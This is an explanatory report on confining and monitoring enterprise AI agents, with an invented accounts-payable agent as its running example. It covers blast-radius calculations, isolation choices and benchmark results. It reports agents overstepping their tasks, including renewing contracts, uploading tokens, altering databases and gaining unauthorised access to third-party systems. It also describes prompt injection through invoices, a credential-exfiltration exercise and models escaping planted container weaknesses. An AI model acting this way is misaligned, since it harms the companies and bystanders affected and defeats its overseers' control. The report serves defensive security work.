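# Sandboxing and monitoring AI agents in enterprise deployments: how to measure security posture, and what the measurement cannot show

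## What enterprise agents are, and what it means to confine, watch and rate them

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again until the task ends or it needs an answer from a person. The agent acts through tools, which are functions it can call, such as a mailbox, a database query or a command shell. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent by its freedom to direct its own steps, whereas older automation follows a fixed script.

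Companies already know how to manage employees, who can notice something odd and ask about it, and conventional software, which is fast but follows paths its developers set. An agent works at the speed of software but chooses its own path. It may continue where an employee would have asked and a program would have stopped. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, starts from this comparison and adds that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. A company that runs agents therefore has to limit what they can do, watch what they do, and be able to judge how well it does both.

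### One invoice, from request to effect

The running example is an invented company with an accounts-payable agent, and all figures about them are also invented. The agent handles 2,000 supplier invoices a day and starts a fresh run for each one. It has four tools: a mailbox it can read and send from, a ledger that holds purchase orders and supplier records, a payment interface that sends instructions to the bank, and a Python shell for calculations and awkward file formats. The company runs the agent on its own servers and rents the model from an outside provider.

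A supplier emails an invoice for replacement pumps. The harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions, context and tools, starts a run. It combines the company's standing instructions, a description of the four tools, and the email with its attachment into one long text, which it sends to the model's provider. The model can only return text, and here that text includes a request to look up the purchase order. Octopus Deploy, a vendor of deployment software, likens the model inside such an agent to a string function that takes a prompt and returns a response, and that cannot read a file or save a record on its own.

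The harness picks out the request and calls the ledger tool. The ledger returns the purchase order because the call carries a credential, a token the company issued to the agent. The harness adds the purchase order to the context and calls the model again. This invoice has forty line items in a spreadsheet, so the model writes a few lines of Python to add them up. The harness runs the code in the execution environment, which is the process, container, virtual machine or device where the agent's code and commands run. The total agrees with the purchase order. The model requests a payment, the payment interface checks the request's credential, and the bank moves the money. Until the bank moved the money, the run had changed nothing outside the company, though it had already sent the invoice and the purchase order to the model's provider. The full sequence of messages, tool calls and results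 is the run's trajectory.

The word "harness" has no agreed definition. Anthropic uses it for the instructions and guardrails the model works under. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) places it between the environment (the files, browsers and databases the agent acts on) and the platform (the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent). This report follows OpenAI's guide, which uses the word for a software layer that coordinates the work. The guide also warns that a harness does not isolate anything by itself. If it runs a Python script on a server with open network access, the script has open network access. Isolation comes from a sandbox, an execution environment in which something outside the agent restricts access to files, processes and the network.

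Testing the model alone reveals little about the agent, because the parts work together. Liu argues for judging model and harness as a pair and cites an early result on HumanEval, a set of coding problems. An iterative loop around GPT-3.5 raised its accuracy from 48.1% to 95.1%, higher than the stronger GPT-4 scored in a single pass. This result concerns ability rather than safety, but the reasoning carries over, because the same model can do very different amounts of damage depending on the tools and credentials around it.

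### Who runs the agent, and who controls what

An agent on an employee's machine usually works with that employee's files, programs and logins. Octopus Deploy describes the typical setup as a personal assortment of connectors and credentials that nobody meant to distribute or recreate. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs this way, with access to the user's files, shell and network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says coding agents are of limited use without that access. The employer controls the laptop, but prompts, retrieved documents and tool results may still go to the model's provider.

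A shared agent on company servers, such as the accounts-payable agent, has a narrower job. The company runs the harness and execution environment and manages the credentials and access rules, while the provider supplies only the model's output. Octopus Deploy argues that the word "sandbox" has little meaning for shared agents, because their tools are ordinary web services that existing security practice can protect. This seems right for the mailbox, the ledger and the payment interface. It is much less convincing for the Python shell, which will run whatever code the model writes and needs confining as much on a server as on a laptop.

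When a provider runs the whole agent, it takes on more of the work of securing the infrastructure and the service and keeping customers separate from one another. For example, when Claude runs code in claude.ai, it uses a container on Anthropic's infrastructure, where the company was mostly concerned with the traditional problems of protecting its own systems and separating customers. The customer still decides who may invoke the agent, which data and applications it may use, how much authority it has and when a person must approve its actions. For mixed arrangements, OpenAI's rule is that the customer remains responsible for a connector it operates inside its own network, even when a remote agent starts the request.

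| | Employee's machine | Company servers | Provider's platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Usually an outside provider | Usually an outside provider | Provider |
| Harness | Employee, within company policy | Company | Provider |
| Execution environment | Company, through its control of the device | Company | Provider, except for connectors the company hosts |
| Credentials | Often the employee's own | Company issues them to the agent | Company grants access; the provider may store and enforce it |
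| Data, authority and approvals | Company and employee | Company | Company |

The right-hand column matters for measurement because a company can inspect its own servers, but to assess the provider's isolation it must rely on whatever evidence the provider can supply.

### Four sources of harm

An agent can do damage because it makes a mistake, is manipulated through prompt injection, exceeds its task with no attacker involved, or is misused by its own user. These four categories combine two lists that Anthropic drew up for its own products.

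An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what it is acting on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "cancel my job", and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a shared computing cluster, though that job could have belonged to someone else. The accounts-payable agent makes the same kind of error when it confuses two suppliers with nearly identical names and pays the wrong one.

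Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that redirects the agent to someone else's purpose. The model receives the company's instructions and the supplier's email as parts of one text, and it may treat a sentence in the email as an order. An attacker therefore doesn't need an account on the system. For this reason, *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists the "malicious content provider" as a separate class of adversary who controls a web page or document and waits for an agent to read it. For the invented company, this could be anyone who can send an invoice. The survey advises operators to assume that the agent may follow any malicious instruction that reaches the model.

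Agents also exceed their task while trying to help. In a scenario from OpenAI's guide, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep working. The vendor and amount may be within the rules, but the renewal is a new contract, which the agent was not asked to sign. Anthropic reports real cases among its own engineers, including an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster and another that attempted changes to a production database. The same post treats models pursuing goals of their own (misalignment) as a separate cause, which the company was not seeing in practice at the time. Anthropic has since published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. When an agent goes beyond its task unprompted, a company that only deploys it often cannot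 tell whether it was too eager to help or pursuing a goal of its own.

Users' motives for misuse range from intent to cause harm to impatience with an annoying check. Misuse is not always easy to separate from injection. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine instructions. In 25 repeats of that prompt, the agent sent cloud credentials to an outside address 24 times. The colleague meant no harm, so the case falls between injection and misuse.

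A rule that blocks the outside address stops the credentials from leaving whether an attacker, a careless employee or an overeager model started the transfer. The cause matters much more for detecting the harm. An injected instruction leaves hostile text somewhere in the trajectory, but an overeager action tends to look like sensible problem-solving. When the instruction comes from the user, as in the February exercise, Anthropic found that its classifiers have nothing anomalous to catch.

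### Confinement, monitoring and posture

Confinement limits what an agent can do. It includes the sandbox, egress controls (rules, enforced outside the agent, on which network destinations it may contact), narrow credentials, and tools that reject certain calls. The agent's effective blast radius is what it can still do with all of these in place. Monitoring examines what the agent does. A monitor is a rule, a statistical detector or another model that reads agent activity and raises alerts or blocks the activity. Posture is the security-relevant state of an organisation's agents, permissions, settings and controls at a given time. It includes whether the accounts-payable agent's credential lets it change a supplier's bank details, and whether anyone reads the alerts. A posture score summarises such facts as a number or a grade.

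Whether a company can rely on a control matters more than the technology behind it. Suppose the invented company wants a person to approve every payment above €10,000. It can write this rule into the agent's instructions. This is an advisory control, because the model will usually comply but the company cannot rely on it to do so. The company can also set an enforced control in the payment interface, which then blocks any larger payment that nobody has approved, whatever the model does.

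Advisory controls can be very effective. Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, attacks on its own model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The second figure is more relevant to an agent that accepts email from anyone, since an attacker can send it a new invoice every day.

A model that reviews each payment and can block it is harder to classify. It stops every payment it flags, but it may miss bad ones, so it belongs with the advisory controls. OpenAI concludes that advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not occur automatically. Enforcement guarantees only the rule as written, so the €10,000 limit will always let through a forged invoice for €9,000.

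### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for enforced controls since long before language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, described a problem the Air Force could not then solve. People with different security clearances needed to share one computer, and some of them could write programs for it. Defences at the time kept outsiders out but did little against a malicious user with legitimate access and the means to run code.

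The proposed answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. One can picture the list as a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations, such as read, write or execute, in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements a reference monitor.

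The check must be tamper-proof, since a check that the program can alter gives no protection. It must always be invoked, because any program that runs without it becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough that someone can assure that its analysis and testing are complete, because otherwise nobody can know that the other two conditions hold.

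A commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, met none of these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write a file, the program called the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. The operating system itself would not have qualified as the monitor, because with its supporting software it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several teams had already broken into it.

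The study's second volume calls the mechanism "a device to provide containment of programs in execution" (Anderson). This closely fits an agent with a shell, which writes and executes programs under the influence of text from strangers. Dehghantanha treats the language model as an untrusted code generator, whose output needs validation before anything runs it. The payment limit at the invented company illustrates the three requirements. If the Python shell can reach the bank directly, using a credential left on the server, then the payment interface is not always invoked. If the limit sits in a settings file that the shell can write to, it is not tamper-proof. A rule that compares an amount with a threshold, and an account number with the supplier's record, fits on a page, so a reviewer can check it completely. A language model that judges whether a payment looks legitimate cannot be checked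 completely, however accurate it is on average, so it cannot serve as a reference monitor.

Anderson stated that the concept assumes the system knows who its users are, the machine and its communication lines are physically secure, and the hardware works. Agents add two difficulties that checking each access separately does not remove. One, described by Tallam (2026) in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, is that a sequence of permitted actions can add up to something nobody permitted. For example, the accounts-payable agent is allowed to read a supplier's prices in the ledger and to email suppliers, so it could send one supplier's prices to a competitor without exceeding its permissions. Tallam proposes making later decisions depend on what the agent has already read, and has a working policy engine but no full test against live agents yet.

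The other difficulty has an older name, the confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority because someone with less authority induced it to. Anderson's monitor checks what the user behind the program is allowed to do. The accounts-payable agent acts for the company, which is allowed to pay its suppliers, so the check passes even if the request to pay came from a sentence that a supplier hid in an invoice.

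## Listing what each agent can reach and the most harm it could complete

If a sentence hidden in an invoice can make an agent misuse its authority, the damage depends on how much authority the agent has. A company therefore needs to know what each of its agents can reach and the most harm it could do before someone intervened. It first needs to find all its agents, since it may not know about some of them.

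### Finding the agents and naming their owners

OpenAI's checklist for heads of security starts with an inventory of every agent, including pilot projects. Each entry lists an accountable owner, the agent's business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. Asking teams to declare their agents will identify some of them. Others may turn up in bills from model providers, network traffic to those providers, the applications that employees have connected to their email, and logs of the credentials that company systems accepted.

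The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies, recommends a trusted registry that ties each agent's identity to an approved role. The organisation should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. Suppose the invented company has 14 agents in its registry and its logs show 16 running, 13 of them registered. Three agents are then running without approval. One registered agent has stopped running, but its credentials may still open the ledger.

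The agencies also advise denying access to any agent or cryptographic key not in the registry. This can stop an agent that the search missed, but only if the agent has its own identity. If it runs on an analyst's laptop under the analyst's login, the registry cannot be used to distinguish the agent from the analyst. Some agents start other agents, and operators cannot always see these chains of delegation. The inventory should therefore record whether an agent can start others and whose credentials those agents would use.

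The owner should be someone who can say what the agent is for and has the power to switch it off. For the accounts-payable agent, this is probably the head of accounts payable. The engineer who installed it may know exactly which systems it can reach but not whether it should be renewing a subscription. Once the purpose is written down, the owner can remove any permission that it doesn't require.

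### What an agent can reach, and who can influence it

An agent's reachable surface, in OpenAI's terms, is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact. The inventory should list what the credentials allow, including access the agent has never used. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

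Tool names are a poor guide too. Access to a ticketing system might mean searching tickets, changing them or administering the whole service. OpenAI recommends recording the expected effect of each capability and reviewing new actions before the agent can use them, because an update can give a read-only connector the power to write. For the accounts-payable agent, the list might look like this:

| Tool | What it can reach | How outsiders' text gets in | Effects to consider | Can the company undo them? |
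|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Supplier correspondence and any email address | Anyone can send an email | Sending company data to a stranger | No |
| Ledger | Purchase orders, prices and supplier records | Staff or the agent copy supplier text into records | Changing a supplier's bank details, if the credential allows it | Usually, once someone notices |
| Payment interface | The company's bank accounts | Payment references may contain supplier text | Paying the wrong account | Sometimes, with help from the bank or recipient |
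| Python shell | Files, network connections and credentials available on the server | Attachments supply the data it processes | Anything that those files, connections and credentials permit | Depends on the effect |

The next step is to trace which of these inputs can influence which actions, and Dehghantanha proposes doing this with a causal threat graph. Each node is a stage in the agent's work or a state of the system, and each arrow shows how a compromise at one node leads to a compromise at another. The reviewer labels each arrow with the technique an attacker would use and the conditions it needs, then marks where a control could break the path.

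One path at the invented company goes from a supplier's attachment into the model's context, then to a payment request and the bank. A longer path goes through the ledger, where the agent copies a comment from an invoice into the supplier's record in today's run and reads it as company data in next week's. Checking only incoming email would miss this second exposure. For each path, the reviewer needs to find a control that still works if the model does what the attacker wants.

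OpenAI suggests starting with individual components, such as credentials, the execution environment and tools, because they are easier to model than the whole system. The agencies warn that this is not enough for agents, whose failures often come from interactions between components. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety-engineering method that studies the system as a whole. A company can reasonably begin with the components if it then traces the complete paths through them.

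The organization then marks the effects it cannot undo. The agencies recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A small case in GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) shows why reversibility should have its own column. An AI assistant that was supposed to book gym classes for its user changed the booking system without approval. It removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put that customer back. The harm required no attacker and fell on someone who had never used the assistant.

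### Permissions that are dangerous together

An agent can be dangerous even if a reviewer has separately approved its access to the mailbox, the ledger and the payment interface, because the risk can come from the combination. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can place an instruction where the agent will read it, telling the agent to collect the data and send it to the attacker.

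Removing any one of them blocks this route to theft, although finding every outgoing channel is difficult. Data can leave through an image loaded from the web or a link the user clicks. A single tool may also provide all of them. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector for agents, which could read public issues that anyone could write, open private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it found.

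Software engineers already had a rule of this form. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, tells developers in *The Rule Of 2* to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Programmers will make mistakes, and the rule is meant to keep those mistakes away from the places where they would do the most damage.

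Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies the same form to prompt injection and draws on Willison's trifecta. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three in the same session, Meta says the agent should not operate autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the company needs another reliable way to validate them. Meta's rule mainly adds changing state to Willison's trifecta. Willison (2025) welcomed the addition in *New prompt injection papers* because the trifecta covered only data theft. An agent could pay a forged invoice, for example, without disclosing any data.

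The accounts-payable agent has all three properties. Following Meta's worked examples, the company could accept email only from trustworthy senders, but a real supplier can be dishonest or lose control of its mailbox. Without the ledger, the agent could not match invoices to orders. The remaining option is to limit the agent's outgoing actions by restricting email to known addresses, requiring approval for some or all payments, and closing the shell's network connections.

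The alternative is to keep all three properties and try to filter out malicious text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), as summarised by Willison, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the defences were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates. Those results are a year old, and Anthropic's more recent figure is far better, at 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. That rate is still too high for an agent that reads mail from strangers and has access to a bank account.

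Meta says its rule supplements other security measures. The rule doesn't address ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges, so an agent that reads only trusted material can comply and still delete the wrong records. Meta also acknowledges that people may approve warnings without reading them, and that human approval is poorly suited to background processes. The rule applies to one session at a time, so if one run saves an attacker's text in the ledger and the next treats the ledger as trusted, both may appear to comply. The company running the agent has to keep treating that text as untrusted wherever it goes.

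Dangerous combinations can also build up after the first review. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts, whose permissions the organisation checks only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the actions carry a trusted identity. An organisation keeping an inventory should therefore review the whole combination again whenever an agent gains a new tool or another agent starts to rely on it.

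### From permissions to a figure

The effective blast radius accounts for the harm that controls would prevent, which the reachable surface does not. OpenAI adds the maximum completed effect, which is the most serious result an agent can bring about before an independent person or system must decide whether it may continue. A second call to the same model with the same email in its context would hardly count as independent, since the email could mislead it again.

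OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad because it reads sensitive records and prepares external messages. If a person must approve each message, the agent cannot disclose the records by email on its own. But it has already read them and could disclose them through another permitted channel. Approval therefore lowers the maximum completed effect for email but does not necessarily remove disclosure from the blast radius.

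Payments are easier to put a number on. Suppose the invented company gives its agent a dollar account for American suppliers. The payment interface enforces a cap of $5,000 a payment and 40 payments an hour, and the company expects to need two hours to notice a problem and stop the agent. The most that can leave the account is

$5,000 × 40 × 2 = $400,000.

This is an upper bound, since some of the payments might be genuine. None of them would trigger the company's rule that a person must approve any payment above €10,000. The limit of 40 payments also has to apply to the whole account. The company starts a new run for every invoice, so a limit per run would achieve very little.

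The two-hour stopping time is the weakest part of the calculation because it is only an estimate of how quickly people will respond, while the payment interface can enforce the amount and the rate. If the trouble starts at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 8 a.m. on Monday, the agent has 62 hours and the bound rises to $12.4 million, assuming the account holds that much. Adding a limit of $100,000 in any 24 hours would reduce the two-hour figure to $100,000 and the weekend figure to $300,000. The stopping time also runs until the payments stop, which may be after the task ends, because OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave a credential valid elsewhere.

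Now suppose a person must approve every new payee. A stranger who sends a malicious invoice can receive nothing until someone approves the account. The agent could still send $400,000 to existing suppliers by paying invoices twice or inflating the amounts. The company would probably recover much of that from honest suppliers, but a dishonest supplier who is already on the list could be the attacker. The approval rule sharply reduces the number of people who could profit, but the most the agent could send is still $400,000.

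This improvement depends on what else the agent can do. If it can change the bank details in an existing supplier's record, it can send that supplier's payments to a stranger's account, which restores the original exposure. The company should treat a supplier with changed bank details as a new payee and keep the approved details where the agent cannot edit them. Mistakenly approving a new payee can also expose the full $400,000 unless new payees have a lower limit.

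The payment limits do not protect confidential data. The agent could send every supplier's prices to a competitor in a single email, and stopping it after two hours would not undo the disclosure. The company can estimate the loss from the number and sensitivity of the records, but without an equivalent of the payment cap, it cannot calculate a maximum.

Altered records are different because they can keep causing harm after the agent stops. If the agent changes a supplier's bank details in the ledger, an employee may use them for an ordinary payment next month. The agent may also delete evidence the company needs to find out what happened. The inventory should list these effects separately, because adding a guess about lost confidentiality to the $400,000 would make a fairly solid figure less useful.

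### How far the Five Eyes agencies would let agents go

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (CISA, 2026) is much more cautious than OpenAI's guidance. CISA, the US cyber security agency, announced it on 1 May and wrote it with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom).

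The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also advise organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work where possible, including dropping low-value processes. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

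This advice rules out many uses without listing forbidden industries or job titles. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* summarised it as using agents only where strictly necessary. The agencies' wording is less strict and would allow a merely convenient agent if its task were low-risk and non-sensitive. The accounts-payable agent would still have trouble qualifying, since it moves money and reads confidential prices.

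The guidance on implementation is harder to interpret. The agencies recommend human approval for high-impact actions and temporary credentials for privileged ones, which would be unnecessary if agents never did such work. They also recommend phased deployment with gradually increasing access and autonomy. The most coherent reading is that organisations should begin with low-risk work and need evidence from operation before going further. But the agencies don't give a threshold for "low-risk" or say how much evidence would justify an agent that handles sensitive data.

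A 24 July statement from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) supports this reading. The directorate was responding to an OpenAI test in which models had accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It stressed that OpenAI had deliberately left some deployment safeguards off, so the test did not represent normal use. It encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges, and referred them back to the May guidance.

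The case for a looser rule is partly practical. Xage's *Before AI Agents Capture the Keys to the Enterprise* accepts the agencies' warning about broad access but argues that companies will adopt agents anyway because the potential value is too large to ignore. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push users towards less governed alternatives. Xage sells security products and OpenAI sells agents, so both have an interest in wider adoption. OpenAI gives no figures for how often this happens, but the concern is plausible. An accounts clerk who cannot use the company's agent might give the same invoices to a personal one, which would be outside the company's registry and payment cap.

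A literal reading of "non-sensitive" would also exclude much of what makes agents useful. An assistant that summarises an employee's email needs to read private messages, even if it cannot send or delete anything. It would be labelled "sensitive", as would an agent that can empty a bank account. Comparing the most harm each could complete distinguishes them much better, although the email assistant still needs protection against disclosure.

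The cautious option for the accounts-payable agent is to let it match invoices and prepare payments while a person releases each one. At one minute per invoice, reviewing 2,000 invoices a day would take about 33 hours, or more than four full-time employees. The company could reduce that work by requiring approval only for new payees, changed bank details and unusual amounts, but it would then accept up to $400,000 of exposure to existing suppliers. It should make that choice before the agent goes live and record the owner's name beside the figure.

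## Choosing where the agent's code runs

The $400,000 limit fails if code in the agent's Python shell finds a bank credential on the server or takes control of the server. The company can keep the credential elsewhere, but to stop the code from taking control, it has to choose how to isolate the code from the server.

The operating system's kernel has full control of the machine. To open a file or a network connection, a program makes a system call, which the kernel grants or refuses. The kernel is very large, and a flaw in how it handles some unusual request can let a program take over the machine. The ways of isolating an agent's code differ mainly in which kernel handles its system calls and what protection remains if that kernel fails.

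### From a restricted process to a separate machine

The lightest option keeps the code on the host, the machine the company wants to protect, and has the host's kernel block more of the code's requests. On Linux, namespaces give a program a private view of the system, which may hide most files or the whole network. System-call filters make the kernel reject certain kinds of request. Bubblewrap is a small utility that starts a program under such restrictions, and Seatbelt does a comparable job on a Mac by enforcing a written policy. Even a separate user account gives some protection. Nagashima (2026), in *Coding Agents in KVM*, points out that it needs very little setup, but the agent can still read any file open to that account and needs an administrator to change the system.

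These restrictions depend on the same kernel that hostile code would attack. The open-source project gVisor, which offers an alternative, describes a program confined this way as "one system call away from host compromise". A filter also works best when it allows only the calls a particular program needs. Nobody knows in advance what code a model will write, so a filter for an agent has to leave much of the kernel open.

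A container packages a program with the files and libraries it needs and runs it under similar kernel restrictions, with limits on memory and processor time. The company can build one image and start identical copies from it. *Tracekit Box* (2026) observes that all the containers on a machine share its kernel, so a kernel bug that affects one affects them all. Careless settings can undo the isolation even without a bug. Nagashima's examples are giving a container access to the service that manages the containers, sharing the host's folders with it, and granting it extra kernel privileges.

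gVisor puts a second kernel in between. Its main component, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements much of Linux in Go, a memory-safe language. gVisor intercepts each system call from the agent's code and the Sentry answers it. If the code asks for its own process number, the Sentry looks the number up in its own table and makes no call to the host. Other requests do need something from the host, so the Sentry can make a limited set of calls itself, and a helper process called the Gofer supplies files. An attacker would have to exploit the Sentry and then the host's kernel, and the two share no code. gVisor does not stop code from misusing files and connections that the company has given it, or from exploiting side channels, which leak data through the processor's own behaviour.

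A virtual machine (VM) gives the code its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel, on simulated hardware. The hypervisor, the software that runs VMs, uses processor features to isolate the guest from the host. An attacker who compromises the guest kernel controls only the guest and needs another flaw, in the hypervisor or the simulated devices, to escape it.

A microVM has fewer devices that could contain such a flaw. Firecracker, which AWS wrote for short cloud workloads, offers little more than a network device, a storage device and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. *Firecracker* (2020) describes a wrapper called the jailer, which puts the Firecracker process itself in a restrictive sandbox before the guest starts. Kata Containers similarly runs each container inside its own lightweight VM.

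A full VM can hold an entire desktop. Nagashima's KVM-Agent gives a coding agent an Ubuntu machine with administrator rights, so that it can install compilers and repair dependencies without asking anyone. A full VM takes more memory and maintenance than a microVM and exposes more devices to attack. An agent with administrator rights can also switch off the VM's firewall and rewrite its logs, so the company has to keep the rules and records it relies on outside the VM. It also has to be careful about what it puts inside, because a shared clipboard can expose whatever the user last copied, and deleting the VM does not revoke an access token stolen from it.

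A separate physical machine leaves no path from guest to host, because no trusted work runs on it. The company has to recover the machine from outside after a compromise. Physical separation also doesn't limit what the agent can do with the credentials and network access it receives, so an agent on a spare laptop that holds the bank credential could still empty the account.

Experts do not agree on a complete ranking of these options. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below Kata's because the host still handles some system calls. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that virtualisation hardware alone does not make a system safer, because the code that simulates devices for a VM can be more complex than a system call. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but declines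 to rank Seatbelt because its position depends on the attack. For a company, the large gain in isolation comes from moving from a shared kernel to a separate one. The company can then reasonably choose between gVisor and a microVM based on compatibility and available hardware.

### Whether an agent can break out of a container

That step is worth taking only if someone could exploit the shared kernel, and the agent itself may be able to. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduces SandboxEscapeBench to measure this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford released the benchmark in March 2026. In each test, a model ran in a container inside a VM and was told to escape the container and read a file on the VM. A model that escaped was still inside the VM, isolated from real systems.

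The researchers planted a known weakness in each of 18 tasks. Four weaknesses were in orchestration (the software that manages groups of containers), eight in the container software and its settings, and six in the kernel. The models had a shell and knew that they were in a container, but in the standard test the researchers did not tell them which weakness was present. Nobody monitored the models or tried to stop them. Each model had five attempts at each task.

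The first round tested nine models: Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1. The large models reliably exploited misconfigurations, such as containers with excessive privileges or access to the management service. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of their attempts at medium-difficulty tasks, which mostly involved known flaws in container software or the kernel. No model solved any task at the two hardest levels. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

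These results were out of date within about two months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved every task at least once, whereas Opus 4.5 had succeeded in roughly half of its attempts (the paper gives both 49% and 56%). In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, the model crashed its own sandbox, which the researchers counted as a failure because in real use a crash would attract attention and end the agent's run. They also tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5. These later runs allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), forty times the original budget, so some of the improvement may come from longer attempts.

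The results show that a company can no longer rely on an agent being unable to exploit a known weakness. Because the weaknesses were planted, the results do not measure how likely an agent is to escape from a patched and carefully configured container. They also apply only to an agent that is trying to escape and has time and no opposition. During development, models also found four unplanned ways out, which AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* treats as evidence that gaps easily appear even when security-conscious people design the setup.

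Tight settings deal with the first class of weakness, and patching promptly deals with known flaws in the kernel and container software. A separate kernel also protects the host against unpublished shared-kernel flaws. Marchand and colleagues report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends hypervisor isolation as a bare minimum, with containers inside it to remove unnecessary privileges. According to TPI's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, also argued for VMs over containers in a filing to the US standards agency NIST. SandboxEscapeBench did not test escapes from a hypervisor, so its results are stronger evidence against relying on containers alone than they are evidence that VMs will prevent escapes.

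### What stronger isolation costs

Slow start-up is the usual objection to VMs. Segarra, Penna and colleagues (2026), in *Nanvix*, measured how long a small web request took to get a reply when nothing was yet running. The median was 3 milliseconds for an ordinary process, 161 for gVisor and 1,055 for Firecracker. Starting Firecracker from a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine that has already booted, cut its median to 69 milliseconds. One in a hundred gVisor starts took longer than 1,185 milliseconds.

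Segarra and colleagues are developing a rival system, and other reported start times for Firecracker are lower. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025) reports average starts of 94 to 96 milliseconds, or about 30 with a pre-configured machine, and AWS advertises less than 125. Much of the difference probably comes from what was timed. The 2025 test stopped timing when software inside the microVM reported that it was ready, whereas Segarra and colleagues also counted the network setup and the reply.

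Even the slowest start-up time would barely delay the invented company's work. Starting a fresh Firecracker machine for each of 2,000 invoices would add about 35 minutes of waiting over a day, or a little over two minutes if the machines started from snapshots. By comparison, *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, gives 0.5 to 3 seconds for a single model response, and each invoice needs several. Capacity would not be a problem either, because the server in Segarra's test could handle 43 requests a second with a fresh Firecracker machine for each, and the company receives an average of one invoice every 43 seconds.

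A lighter sandbox makes more sense for agents that run many tiny commands. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs are disproportionately heavy for a Python command that finishes in 50 milliseconds, and aims to start in under 10. Another solution is to start one VM per task and run all the task's commands inside it. The accounts-payable agent could safely do this within one invoice. If it kept the VM for the next invoice, a file from one supplier could affect the processing of another's.

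Slow runs often have causes other than the sandbox. *Readie* (2026) attributes long start-up times to fetching the packages and data that a script needs. *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) cites a finding by Moebius and colleagues that with Node.js, a large JavaScript runtime, starting the application added much more overhead than starting the sandbox. A company that wants faster runs may gain more by building its Python packages into the image than by weakening the isolation.

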